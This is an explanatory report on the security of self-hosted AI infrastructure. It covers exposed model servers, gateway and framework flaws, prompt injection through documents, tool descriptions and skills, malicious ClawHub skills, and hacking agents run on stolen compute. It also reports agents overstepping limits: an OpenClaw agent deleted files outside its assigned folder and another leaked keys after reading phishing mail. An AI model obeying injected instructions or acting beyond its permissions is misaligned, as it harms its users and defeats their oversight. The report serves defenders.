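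*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral set up in late October to imitate Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM and record the requests they received. The first malicious request came within five hours. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of those addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Roughly three quarters of the requests were checks on which models were installed, which version was running or whether the server was working. Another 7.5% were attempts to find passwords and keys in files that have nothing to do with AI.

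Many of the visitors who did use a model were testing it. They asked it to name itself, or gave it a riddle about sheep, changing the numbers each time to catch decoys with canned replies. One client sent the same simple arithmetic problem 6,408 times. Attempts to get around refusals came from only about 33 addresses.

A few visitors tried to replace the decoy's model with another. On a real server, this could do more harm than using the model for free, because whoever controls the answers can also insert tool calls, which the owner's agent might then carry out.

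Other decoys also attracted mostly reconnaissance. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" in about three months, and that their main purpose was to map systems for later attacks. CyberDesserts ran a decoy for 72 hours and saw no targeted attack on a model. Seven coordinated addresses sent three quarters of the traffic, and they behaved like a commercial scanning service. A large total of "attacks" may therefore include many visits from companies counting open servers.

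### Reselling access

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for the theft of cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. In the worst case it modelled, the victim would pay $46,000 a day. People now also use the term for unauthorized use of open model servers. The owner of a self-run server pays for electricity and gets slower answers, whereas charges on a stolen cloud account can keep growing until somebody notices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), based on the work of Google's incident-response team Mandiant, describes fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands and an underground market for the credentials.

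An open Ollama server might also lead to this kind of bill. Rapid7 found that 79% of the servers listed at least one cloud model, which runs on Ollama's computers instead of the owner's. If the owner has signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use these models through that account. Rapid7 sent the models no requests, so it couldn't tell how many of the servers were signed in.

Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe an organised resale business in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoys run by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions, about 972 a day. Bots first searched the internet for open servers. On average two to eight hours later, machines linked to an online marketplace tested those servers by trying placeholder keys and checking the quality of the answers. The marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40%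 to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

Cohen and Fogel link the tests to the marketplace based on shared infrastructure and timing. But a small Llama model on an open server is no substitute for a leading commercial model, so much of what the marketplace sold probably came from stolen keys or gateways connected to paid accounts.

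### Hacking agents on borrowed models

Intruders have also used open servers to run the models behind hacking agents. An agent sends its instructions, tools and progress with every request, so anyone who records the requests can read the whole plan. But Ollama doesn't log requests by default, and an owner who doesn't know that a server is open is unlikely to be watching it.

In spring 2026 Zenity Labs caught three such operators on its decoys. One sent an Ollama decoy a 140,000-character prompt for Strix, an agent that tests systems for weaknesses, and directed the agent at a real French auction site. Zenity blocked the attempt. Another connected HexStrike AI, a collection of 150 hacking tools, but gave it no target. The third used OpenAI's coding agent Codex through a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key, and included instructions that discouraged refusals.

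On 12 June, Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to develop an automated hacking tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) explains that the tool gave the model one narrow job at a time, such as identifying a program or matching it to known flaws. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and ordinary code checked whether it had worked. Over eight and a half hours, the developer added stages and rewrote others, then returned two days later with the improved version. The tool asked for at least seven models by name, including three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the developer had probably built it for paid services and switched to a free server.

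Every target was on a private practice network. Clark acknowledges that the tool could have a legitimate purpose, though using someone else's server without permission is illegal.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that Symantec captured in the summer. Its instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Its operators wrote it to run on any exposed model it could find, so that the server's owner would pay and no provider could ban the operators' account.

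None of these cases shows a borrowed model completing a break-in to a real victim's systems. Most open servers run small models, which are probably better suited to writing spam and phishing messages than to carrying out a long attack. But an intruder who finds a gateway to a leading commercial model has a far more capable tool.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. SentinelOne (the parent of SentinelLABS), Censys, Rapid7, Sysdig, Zenity, Pillar, Symantec and Google all sell security products or services, and Vectoral sells fraud detection. Some of them still published findings that make the danger look smaller, such as Vectoral's 6% and Sysdig's account of the practice network.

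### Flaws in the servers themselves

Everything described so far needs only an open port. Bugs in the server software can give a stranger more access, and a server without a login exposes each new bug to anyone on the internet.

In May 2026 CSO Online reported that researchers at the security company Cyera had found a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482. While quantizing a model, versions before 0.17.1 could read past the end of the block of memory they were supposed to use. A stranger could exploit this to obtain whatever was stored next to the block, which on a busy server might include other people's prompts or access keys.

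Other errors let a stranger write files or run code. In a 2024 flaw called Probllama, Ollama failed to check a value sent by the site it was downloading a model from. An attacker who controlled the site could write files elsewhere on the Ollama server and then take over the server. Ollama's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, but LeakIX found about 1,000 open servers still running vulnerable versions in February 2026. The coded file paths that Rapid7 saw on 55 servers resemble attempts to use the same flaw.

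An attacker can also make a server contact other machines. Three visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to use Ollama's download function to explore the private network behind the decoys. A firewall that blocks an outside visitor may still allow requests from the server, because the server is already inside the network.

llama.cpp's ordinary interface gives strangers fewer options. Trend Micro noted in 2024 that it does little beyond running the model, while Ollama's also lets a caller create, copy and delete models. But llama.cpp also includes a remote procedure server, which allows one computer to hand part of a model's calculations to another. It takes low-level instructions about memory from whoever connects, so a single missing check can let a stranger read or overwrite the program's memory. llama.cpp's maintainers have warned users never to run it on an open network. Gateways such as LiteLLM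 have had serious flaws too, and an intruder there may get the keys to many models at once.

### What keeps strangers out

If no other computer needs the model, the operator can leave Ollama listening on 127.0.0.1 and tell Docker to publish the port only on that address. For remote use, the operator can put the server on a private network or behind a proxy that requires a login. The proxy example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, so the operator has to add the login. A placeholder key copied from a guide adds little protection because intruders try such keys first. CyberDesserts found relatively few vLLM servers in public scans, probably because companies more often run them behind proxies.

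Moving the server to an unusual port protects it very little. About 80% of the AI-related requests to CyberDesserts' decoy went to unusual ports, because the scanners tried the same long list of requests on every open port.

Operators can limit the damage if someone gets in. Restricting outgoing connections to a few trusted model hubs stops a stranger from loading a model from elsewhere. Turning off cloud models protects the owner's account, and updates fix the known flaws. The surveying firm's contractor should also set vLLM to accept connections only from the gateway. Otherwise a visitor could connect to vLLM directly and bypass the gateway's keys, budgets and logs.

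The contractor can check this from a phone connection outside the office. If the server returns its list of models without requiring a key, it is open. If nobody at the firm can explain an entry on the list, the firm has reason to treat the machine as compromised, replace any passwords and keys stored on it, and reinstall it. KIberblick adds that a clean list doesn't rule out a break-in, because intruders can delete their entries.

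These measures depend on someone maintaining the server. Censys tracked four widely used business products for more than two years and found that the share of servers on the oldest versions barely changed, probably because their owners had abandoned them. If the same is true of Ollama servers, a safer default would protect new installations, but many old ones would stay open until the owner or the hosting company switched them off.

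## Gateways and application frameworks

An employee's question passes through two programs, the LangChain application and the gateway, before it reaches the surveying firm's model. These programs hold the firm's documents and access keys, so an intruder may well find them more useful than the model.

### What a gateway does with a request

Suppose the contractor chose LiteLLM, one of the most widely used gateways. It gives each person or application a virtual key that works only at the gateway. Any keys for commercial providers stay on the gateway's server, so employees can use a paid model without seeing the firm's key.

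According to LiteLLM's *Life of a Request*, the gateway first checks that the virtual key is valid and within its budget. It then compares recent traffic with separate limits for the key, the user, the team and the whole server. Next, a router picks a model. If several servers run the same model, the router spreads requests among them and tries another when one fails. If they all fail, it can fall back to a different model. The gateway translates the request into the format the chosen server expects, forwards it and returns the answer. It records the cost and writes its logs only after returning the answer. This saves time, but a burst of simultaneous requests could probably exceed a budget before the gateway updates the totals.

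The contractor can also add guardrails, which are filters on requests and answers. A common one masks names and phone numbers in a request before the model receives it.

A gateway is a good place for these controls because all the traffic passes through it. If the firm had five applications, the contractor could set up the limits, filters and logs once instead of building them into each application, and could cut off a former employee by cancelling one key. This works only if the applications have no other route to a model. The contractor also has to choose the fallbacks carefully. If the office server fails and the next model on the list belongs to a commercial provider, the gateway will send the firm's contract passages to that provider without anyone having decided to share them.

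LiteLLM's free version can mask personal data and lets operators write their own guardrails, but several ready-made guardrails, including those that hide passwords or call a guard model, require a paid licence. Operators who don't pay may therefore have to write those filters themselves.

A gateway is a valuable target because an intruder who controls one can read every prompt and answer, spend money with the stored keys, and change the answers that agents act on. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a study for the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is in about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data.

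### What Wiz found in LiteLLM

In February 2026 Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and tested whether they accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. The key worked on 294 of them, or 9.6%. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that 191 of these gateways had no key set, so they would have accepted anything, and the other 103 still used the example key.

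A second scan in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz thinks most were decoys or test systems, so the current share is unknown. The February count may also have included decoys.

The administrator key, which LiteLLM calls the master key, also turns on the login system. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway without this key treated every visitor as an administrator. To find out what those visitors could do, Wiz's researchers had the coding agent Claude Code search LiteLLM for places where user input might run as code.

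One of these was the custom guardrails feature, which lets an administrator write a filter in Python for the gateway to run. LiteLLM restricted what the code could do when an administrator tested a filter, but not when they saved it for real use. Anyone with administrator access could therefore run any program on the gateway with full privileges. Wiz described this as a serious flaw, while LiteLLM rated its severity at 2.1 out of 10 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) because an attacker needs a highly privileged account. But LiteLLM acknowledged in the same advisory that a stranger could reach the feature if the operator had set no master key. The score is reasonable for a gateway whose operator followed the instructions, but far too low for the 294 that Wiz found.

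Wiz also found a flaw in how LiteLLM checked access to MCP tools. Some users log in to those tools through an outside service such as GitHub, so the gateway let unfamiliar credentials through for that service to check, which meant it also accepted made-up ones. How much an intruder could do depended on which tools the operator had made available to every user. Attackers have exploited this flaw, and Wiz recorded attempts on its own decoys.

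A third problem, which remains, is that administrators can have the gateway forward requests to any address, including the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. In Wiz's tests, this exposed the credentials of the machine running the gateway. LiteLLM has not changed the feature because it trusts its administrators and regards the feature as working as intended. The Hacker News found no report of anyone using this method in a real attack.

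### The October warnings and after

In October the security company Check Point drew attention to two more LiteLLM flaws. Palmer (2026) explains in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* that anyone with an account on an outdated gateway could take it over. One flaw, a missing permission check, let ordinary users change the gateway's configuration and load their own code. The other let them redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and capture the providers' keys.

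LiteLLM had already disclosed at least one of the flaws. In April, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), announced in *Security Update* that version 1.83.0 fixed the missing permission check, and noted that an attacker needed a valid key. Check Point advised installing version 1.83.9 or later, so the October warnings mattered most to operators who had fallen behind on updates.

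Researchers keep finding similar problems. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three other flaws that together let an ordinary user gain administrator rights and then run code. On 6 December 2026, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) listed a new flaw that lets an attacker read files without logging in. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, though only one organisation has scored it. A fix is available, and OffSeq knows of no attacks.

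This record doesn't necessarily mean LiteLLM is worse than other gateways. Its maintainers hired outside auditors in the spring and began paying people who report flaws, and both steps tend to increase the number published. A less popular gateway may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for.

### How an application finds the right passage

Orchestration frameworks save developers from writing the code that connects a model to documents and other programs. Their best-known use is retrieval-augmented generation, which the surveying firm relies on to answer questions from its own files.

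The first step is to split the documents into passages. A passage might be 300 words long and share its last 50 with the next one, so that a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. Passages that are too short lose their context. For example, a clause that says "either party may end this agreement on sixty days' notice" is of little use if the laboratory's name is in an earlier passage. If passages are too long, one vector has to represent several subjects and matches none of them well.

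The database then compares each passage's vector with the question's. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question about notice has the vector *q* = (2, 1, 0) and the clause in the current contract has *d* = (4, 3, 0). By the cosine formula, their similarity is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (2×4 + 1×3 + 0×0) / (√5 × √25) = 11 / 11.18 ≈ 0.98

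Directions to the laboratory, with the vector (0, 3, 4), score only 3 / 11.18, or about 0.27. But the notice clause in an expired contract might have the vector (3, 2, 0), which scores 0.99 and comes first. An expired contract covers the same subjects as its replacement, so similarity alone can't separate them. The contractor can avoid this mistake by storing dates with the passages and searching only contracts that are still in force.

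Inserting the closest passages into the prompt creates two risks that a better model wouldn't remove. The database returns whatever matches, so if the contractor has included salary letters, any employee who asks about pay may see them unless the application checks who is asking. The model also receives the passages and the firm's instructions in one string, so a sentence in a supplier's letter can work as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

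### LangChain, LlamaIndex and the visual builders

LangChain and LlamaIndex are both libraries, so a developer calls them from ordinary code. LangChain is more general. It has connectors for many models, databases and tools, and developers can use its companion, LangGraph, to define an agent as a set of steps with possible routes between them. LlamaIndex began as a tool for searching documents and still has more ways than LangChain to load, split and index them. The two now overlap so much that the contractor could have built the firm's assistant with either.

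Langflow and Flowise let people build an application by drawing it as a diagram. Each box is a step, such as splitting a document or calling a model, and the lines between boxes show where each step's output goes.

| Tool | How people build with it | Main strength | What the operator has to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Python or JavaScript code | Connecting models to many other systems | The application built with it |
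| LlamaIndex | Mostly Python code | Searching documents | The application built with it |
| Langflow | Diagram in a web browser, with editable Python | Quick prototypes | The application and the builder's own server |
| Flowise | Diagram in a web browser, based on JavaScript | Quick prototypes | The application and the builder's own server |

Visual builders let someone with little programming experience set up an assistant in an afternoon. But a builder is a server with its own web page, and it often stores the keys for every service in the diagram. The inexperienced users who benefit most from a builder may also be the least prepared to secure it.

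### When text becomes code

The most serious flaws in these tools tend to arise when text from a model or a user, which the software should treat only as data, reaches a part of the program that acts on it. LiteLLM's custom guardrails are one example.

Cyata (2025), a company that sells security for AI agents, reported in December that LangChain had a subtler version of the problem. LangChain saves its internal objects as text, labeled with a reserved marker so that it can rebuild them later. The function that saved them didn't check whether ordinary data contained the same marker. An attacker could use an instruction hidden in a document to make a model include the marker in its answer. If the application saved the answer in a log or chat history and later loaded it, LangChain would treat the attacker's text as one of its own objects and build it.

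LangChain would only build objects of approved types, most of which were harmless. But Cyata found one type that contacted an outside address as soon as LangChain created it. An attacker could use this to send out passwords and keys from the application's settings, because LangChain filled them in by default when it loaded an object. Cyata suspected that an attacker might also be able to run code directly, but did not find a way. *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), the record of the flaw from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

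The missing check had gone unnoticed for two and a half years in LangChain, one of the most closely examined AI libraries. Its maintainers published a fix within three weeks of the report and also stopped the software from filling in secrets by default.

Langflow is harder to secure because it is designed to run users' code. Each box in a Langflow diagram contains Python that the user can edit, so a mistake in the login system can give a stranger control of the server. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* warns of a flaw of this kind in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. The flaw affects servers with default settings and has a severity score of 9.8. Field Effect, a security company, says attackers combine a login bypass with a way to run code. On 4 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities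 under attack. Neither warning gives the number of victims.

CISA had already listed a Langflow flaw in May 2025, in a function that was meant only to check users' code for errors but also ran parts of it. Flowise had a similar flaw until September 2025, when its maintainers fixed a settings field whose contents the server ran as JavaScript.

In the image tool ComfyUI, the risk comes mainly from add-ons called custom nodes, which thousands of volunteers write for tasks such as sharpening faces. Each is a Python program that runs with the user's own permissions. ComfyUI stores the diagram of nodes used to make an image inside the image file, so someone who likes a picture can open it in ComfyUI, see which nodes they are missing and install them with a few clicks. In June 2024, users discovered that a node pack for connecting ComfyUI to language models had been stealing passwords from their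 browsers. The attack didn't require a flaw in ComfyUI, because the users had installed the node pack themselves.

Applications that people build with these frameworks can have the same weakness even if the framework is sound. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, automatically analysed the code of 5,399 agent programs and flagged 238, or 4.4%, in which text from a prompt could reach a risky tool. In 129 of these the tool could send data out, in 74 it could access files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. (Some programs fall into more than one group.)

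The researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and found that 73 were real problems. Most of the false alarms involved tools that were less dangerous than they looked, such as calculators or read-only searches. The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and found a problem in nine. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than 238. LangChain and LangGraph accounted for 133 of the flagged programs and LlamaIndex for 27, but this may only reflect how many people use each framework.

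### Who should make the software safe

Many of these incidents happened because the operator never changed a setting. Maintainers generally argue that operators are responsible for securing what they install. LiteLLM's security policy, for example, lists attacks that depend on a missing master key as "explicitly not in scope". In its setup guide, LiteLLM tells operators to replace the example key before any real use. It also advises them to keep the number of administrators small, give each application its own limited key and verify the signature on each release.

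There are good reasons for this position. Maintainers can't know whether someone is trying the software on a laptop or running it for a bank, and strict settings make it harder to try. A stricter default can also break applications that depend on the old behaviour. In Wiz's scan, about nine in ten operators had set their own key. No default would have helped operators who installed a secure version and then gave every employee administrator rights.

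Critics reply that the least attentive operators run whatever the defaults are, and that those operators are the ones who need protection. The 294 gateways support this view, because better defaults could have protected nearly all of them. The 191 operators who had set no master key would have had to choose one if LiteLLM had refused to start without it. The other 103 had copied an example key, which they could not have done if the installer had generated a random one. Even experts overlook keys. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that an attacker published a malicious LiteLLM release in October after the company's own staff failed to revoke a leaked master key.

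The maintainers' changes also support the critics. LangChain turned off the automatic loading of secrets, and LiteLLM stopped treating every visitor to a gateway without a key as an administrator. Both projects did so after outsiders had shown how an attacker could use the old defaults. Both remain popular, so it is difficult to argue that safer defaults are impractical, at least in these cases. However, LiteLLM's setup guide still contained the example key in September.

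The evidence on how much such changes help is weaker. Nobody has published a comparison of gateways installed before and after version 1.82.0, and the decoys that spoiled Wiz's August scan would make one difficult. As with Ollama, a safer default can't help on servers that nobody updates. LiteLLM emails its paying customers about major security fixes seven days before it makes them public, while everyone else, including a firm like the surveyors, learns of the flaw when attackers do.

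## Agent wrappers, tool protocols and skills

An agent wrapper lets a model's output trigger actions. The surveying firm's assistant can tell an employee that the soil laboratory needs sixty days' notice. With a wrapper, it can also open the contract, write the letter and send it. A wrong answer can then end a contract by mistake.

### The agent loop

Most wrappers run some version of this loop:

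```
context = system prompt + tool descriptions + user's request

repeat until the step limit:
    reply = model(context)
    call = find_tool_call(reply)
    if there is no call:
        show reply to the user and stop

    decision = check_rules(call)        # a rule can allow, refuse or refer
    if decision is "ask":
        decision = ask_user(call)       # a person can allow or refuse
    if decision is "allow":
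        result = run(call)              # a sandbox can limit the effects
    else:
        result = "refused"

    context = context + call + result   # a filter can check the result
```

One line of the loop calls the model, and the rest is ordinary code. For the notice letter, the loop might run four times, once each to find the contract, read the notice clause, write the letter and send it. The wrapper adds each result to the context because the model retains nothing between calls.

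The comments after the # signs show where a rule, a person, a sandbox or a filter can intervene. Developers can set different rules for different tools. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one setting requires a person to approve every email, while web searches run freely. One agent searches the web and can hand the task to a second agent, which sends the email. The approval rule belongs to the email tool, so it still applies after the handoff.

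A wrapper can also skip all of these checks. The agent then works faster and nobody has to watch it, but its first serious mistake takes effect immediately. The hacking agents that intruders ran on other people's servers used the same kind of loop.

### Tool calls through MCP

Without a shared protocol, developers may need a separate connector for every pairing of an application and a tool. Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could take 10 × 20 = 200 connectors. If they all use MCP, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 30.

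The wrapper contains an MCP client, and each tool, or group of tools, has an MCP server. When the agent starts, the client asks the server what it offers. The server returns a list with entries like this simplified one:

```
name:         find_contract
description:  Returns the contract now in force with a supplier.
input:        supplier (text)
```

The wrapper copies the list into the model's context. When the employee asks about the laboratory, the model outputs a tool call to find_contract with the laboratory's name as input. The client sends the call to the server, which searches the files and returns the contract as text. The wrapper adds that text to the context, and the loop continues.

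The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so it has to act on their contents. A weather tool's description might usefully tell the model to give temperatures in Celsius, but a dishonest author could use it to tell the model to misuse another tool. The wrapper usually loads the descriptions at the start, so such an instruction can work even if the agent never calls the tool it came with. The security company Trail of Bits calls this line jumping and has released a wrapper, mcp-context-protector, to defend against it. A server can also change a description after the user has read it. A client can guard against this by storing the approved text and asking the user again if it changes.

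### Prompt injection

Besides retrieved passages and tool descriptions, prompt injection can come through the web pages and emails an agent reads. These enter its context as results, and nothing forces the model to treat a result purely as information. Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

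Suppose the laboratory sends a letter about its new prices and, at the bottom, asks any assistant summarising it to mention that the car park has moved. An employee asks for a summary and learns about the car park. This is harmless and may be useful, but the laboratory has decided part of what the firm's assistant tells employees. If the agent can also send letters or run commands, a similar instruction could make it do either.

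In February, the American nonprofit MITRE (2026) reviewed incidents involving the agent OpenClaw. It lists prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its settings among the most common attack techniques. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a test in which the security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox and sent it phishing messages. The agent leaked fake access keys and customer records.

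The blog post *Entries for March 7, 2026* warns that an agent is insecure if it can see private data, read content from the internet and send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The surveying firm's agent would have all three abilities, because it reads contracts, receives letters from strangers and sends its own letters. Removing any one of them makes stealing data much harder, even if the model still follows the wrong instruction.

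### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-known open-source agent. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it in Austria as a weekend project in November 2025. It was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that it gained more than 85,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code site GitHub) in about a week in January. By 26 August it had about 388,000, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*.

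OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can browse the web, read and write files, send email, manage a calendar, shop and take screenshots. It can use a model running on the same machine or one from a commercial provider.

Steinberger joined OpenAI early in 2026, and the project moved to a nonprofit, the OpenClaw Foundation. In its announcement on OpenClaw's blog, the foundation promises to keep the software independent and under the MIT licence. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while leading a team at OpenAI, so the project's independence depends partly on OpenAI keeping its commitment. The foundation says people set up 4.5 million new agents a week, but it doesn't say how many stay in use.

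OpenClaw is designed for one trusted user per agent. If several people share an agent, each of them can use every file and account it can reach. Version 2.0 lets several people work in one session, but Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* notes that the developers don't regard its sharing controls as a security boundary.

The same release blocks any installation that would put OpenClaw on a network without a login. Critics had wanted a default like this from Ollama and LiteLLM. But *The trust boundary*, in OpenClaw's documentation, states that the sandbox is off by default and that OpenClaw runs commands directly on the user's machine without asking.

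That default weakens one of Steinberger's complaints about *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. He objected on OpenClaw's blog that the researchers had turned off guardrails, given the agents wide access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He may be right about the guardrails, but ordinary users don't get a sandbox either unless they turn it on.

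ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes an October test in which Parvez Mohammed ran the agent on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model. The agent refused one request to create a file outside its assigned folder, but read, changed and deleted other files outside it. OpenClaw's built-in security check had warned that the sandbox was off.

Some operators have also put OpenClaw on the public internet, although it listens only on the local machine by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 instances on 31 January 2026 by searching for the title of OpenClaw's control page, so the count includes pages that required a login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a count of 40,214 by SecurityScorecard, which rated 63% of them vulnerable. These instances shared 28,663 internet addresses,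 so there may be fewer separate machines. Both Censys and SecurityScorecard sell security services.

### The Trail of Bits audit

OpenClaw's popularity led to many security reports. The project received 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and its maintainers published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. Many of these described the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it was built to do that. The maintainers were judging reports about their own software, but even the 535 flaws they published in under four months are a large number for any project.

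Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw's code under a programme it runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says its engineers use AI models to search open-source software for flaws and help maintainers sort real problems from false alarms. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own report. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, with none critical. The maintainers fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

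The most instructive flaws involved permissions that didn't carry over from one step to the next. Suppose an employee may read the firm's contracts but not send letters in its name. The wrapper checks the employee's permissions when the request arrives. But if it checks only the agent's permissions when the agent later calls the letter tool, the letter goes out, even though both checks worked as written.

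Two other kinds of flaw recurred. OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule that covered one name could miss another. It also sometimes checked one file or action and then used a different one. The auditors also recommended checking permissions throughout a long task, so that an employee who loses access partway through can't keep using an agent that is already running.

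An ordinary program has these problems too, but its developer decides the sequence of steps in advance and can test that sequence. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it goes, so the wrapper has to enforce the user's limits on sequences nobody has tested.

### Malicious skills

A skill teaches an agent how to do a task, such as booking trips through a particular website. Its main part is a text file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for the model on when to use the skill and what commands to run. Many skills also include scripts. OpenClaw users share skills on a public registry called ClawHub.

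ClawHub grew faster than people reviewed its skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that the number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of the year, and that about 78% had neither stars nor comments. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% showed signs of using powerful access, such as running commands or handling passwords. Such access is often legitimate, but it lets a bad skill do a lot of damage.

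At first, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill. *ASTELD* (2026) describes the result, a campaign called ClawHavoc that came to light in February. The attackers mainly showed users a fake error message and persuaded them to run a command that installed password-stealing software. Later reports put the total at 1,184 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account.

ClawHub responded with automatic scanning, and three scanners now check each new version of a skill. VirusTotal checks for known malware, a second scanner for dangerous code patterns, and Nvidia's SkillSpector for hidden instructions and differences between a skill's stated purpose and its behavior. An AI agent called ClawScan uses their findings to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

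| Who checked | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, later scan | More than 10,700 | More than 824 | About 8% |
| ClawScan, by June 2026 | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

The falling share probably reflects some real improvement, because ClawHub removed known malicious skills and banned their publishers. But the three checks used different methods, and ClawScan labelled another 25,504 skills (38% of the total) suspicious. Some malicious skills also got past ClawScan. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found five between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked.

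The scanners rarely agree. Koc (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, found that only one scanner had flagged 81.9% of the flagged skills. Koc, who is the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect, measured agreement by dividing the number of skills that two scanners both flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. For VirusTotal and SkillSpector this is

3,286 / (5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286) ≈ 0.094

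where 1 would mean identical lists. The figure makes the disagreement look a little worse than it is. SkillSpector flagged six times as many skills as VirusTotal, so the result could not have exceeded 0.16 even if SkillSpector had caught everything VirusTotal did. By chance alone, the two would have shared about 2,500 skills.

SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206, but ClawScan received VirusTotal's results before classifying the skills, so the higher overlap doesn't prove that VirusTotal is better at finding malicious skills. The difference may mean that ClawScan detects ordinary malware more readily than harmful instructions in plain English.

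### Honest mistakes in skills

Skills by honest authors can also be dangerous, though estimates of how many vary widely. The high figure in eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* comes from an automated audit. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scanned all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March, then checked 3,428 warnings by hand and found that most were false alarms.

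| Weakness | Source of the risk | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside package with a known flaw | Ordinary software | 1,555, of which 47 let the agent's input reach the flaw |
| Flaw in the author's own code that can run an attacker's commands | Ordinary software | 315 |
| Risky installation command in SKILL.md | New with agents | About 910 |
| Password or key printed where the model can read it | New with agents | 22 confirmed, perhaps 125 more |

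The 315 skills with flaws in the skill author's own code are only 0.6% of the registry, but they deserve the most attention. In a sandbox, Li and colleagues exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tried, but none of their 14 attempts to exploit an outdated package worked. The count of 315 is a minimum because the main scan covered only Python and JavaScript and looked only for flaws that could let an attacker run commands or code.

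Printing a password is riskier in a skill than in an ordinary program, whose log usually stays on the machine. The wrapper copies a skill's output into the model's context, where a later prompt injection could cause the model to reveal the password. The risky installation commands don't run automatically, but the model reads them each time it uses the skill and may follow them. Li and colleagues found such commands in the scripts of only about 40 skills, so a scanner that checks only installation scripts would miss most of them.

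Skill authors rarely fix old flaws. Six months later, they had released new versions of 55% of the skills with outdated packages, but had removed or upgraded the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of cases.

### The same model in a different wrapper

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that an agent's risk depends on both the model and how the wrapper grants permissions and isolates programs. For example, a model's request to delete a folder has no effect if the wrapper has no delete tool, is a brief nuisance in a sandbox with a backup, and may be a disaster on a company's file server.

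Li and colleagues tested part of this argument by giving an agent 200 of the skills their scanner had flagged and planting instructions in the outside content the agent read. In one example, a travel skill expects a city name, and the attacker supplies a command instead. An attacker's command ran with 48.5% of the skills tested.

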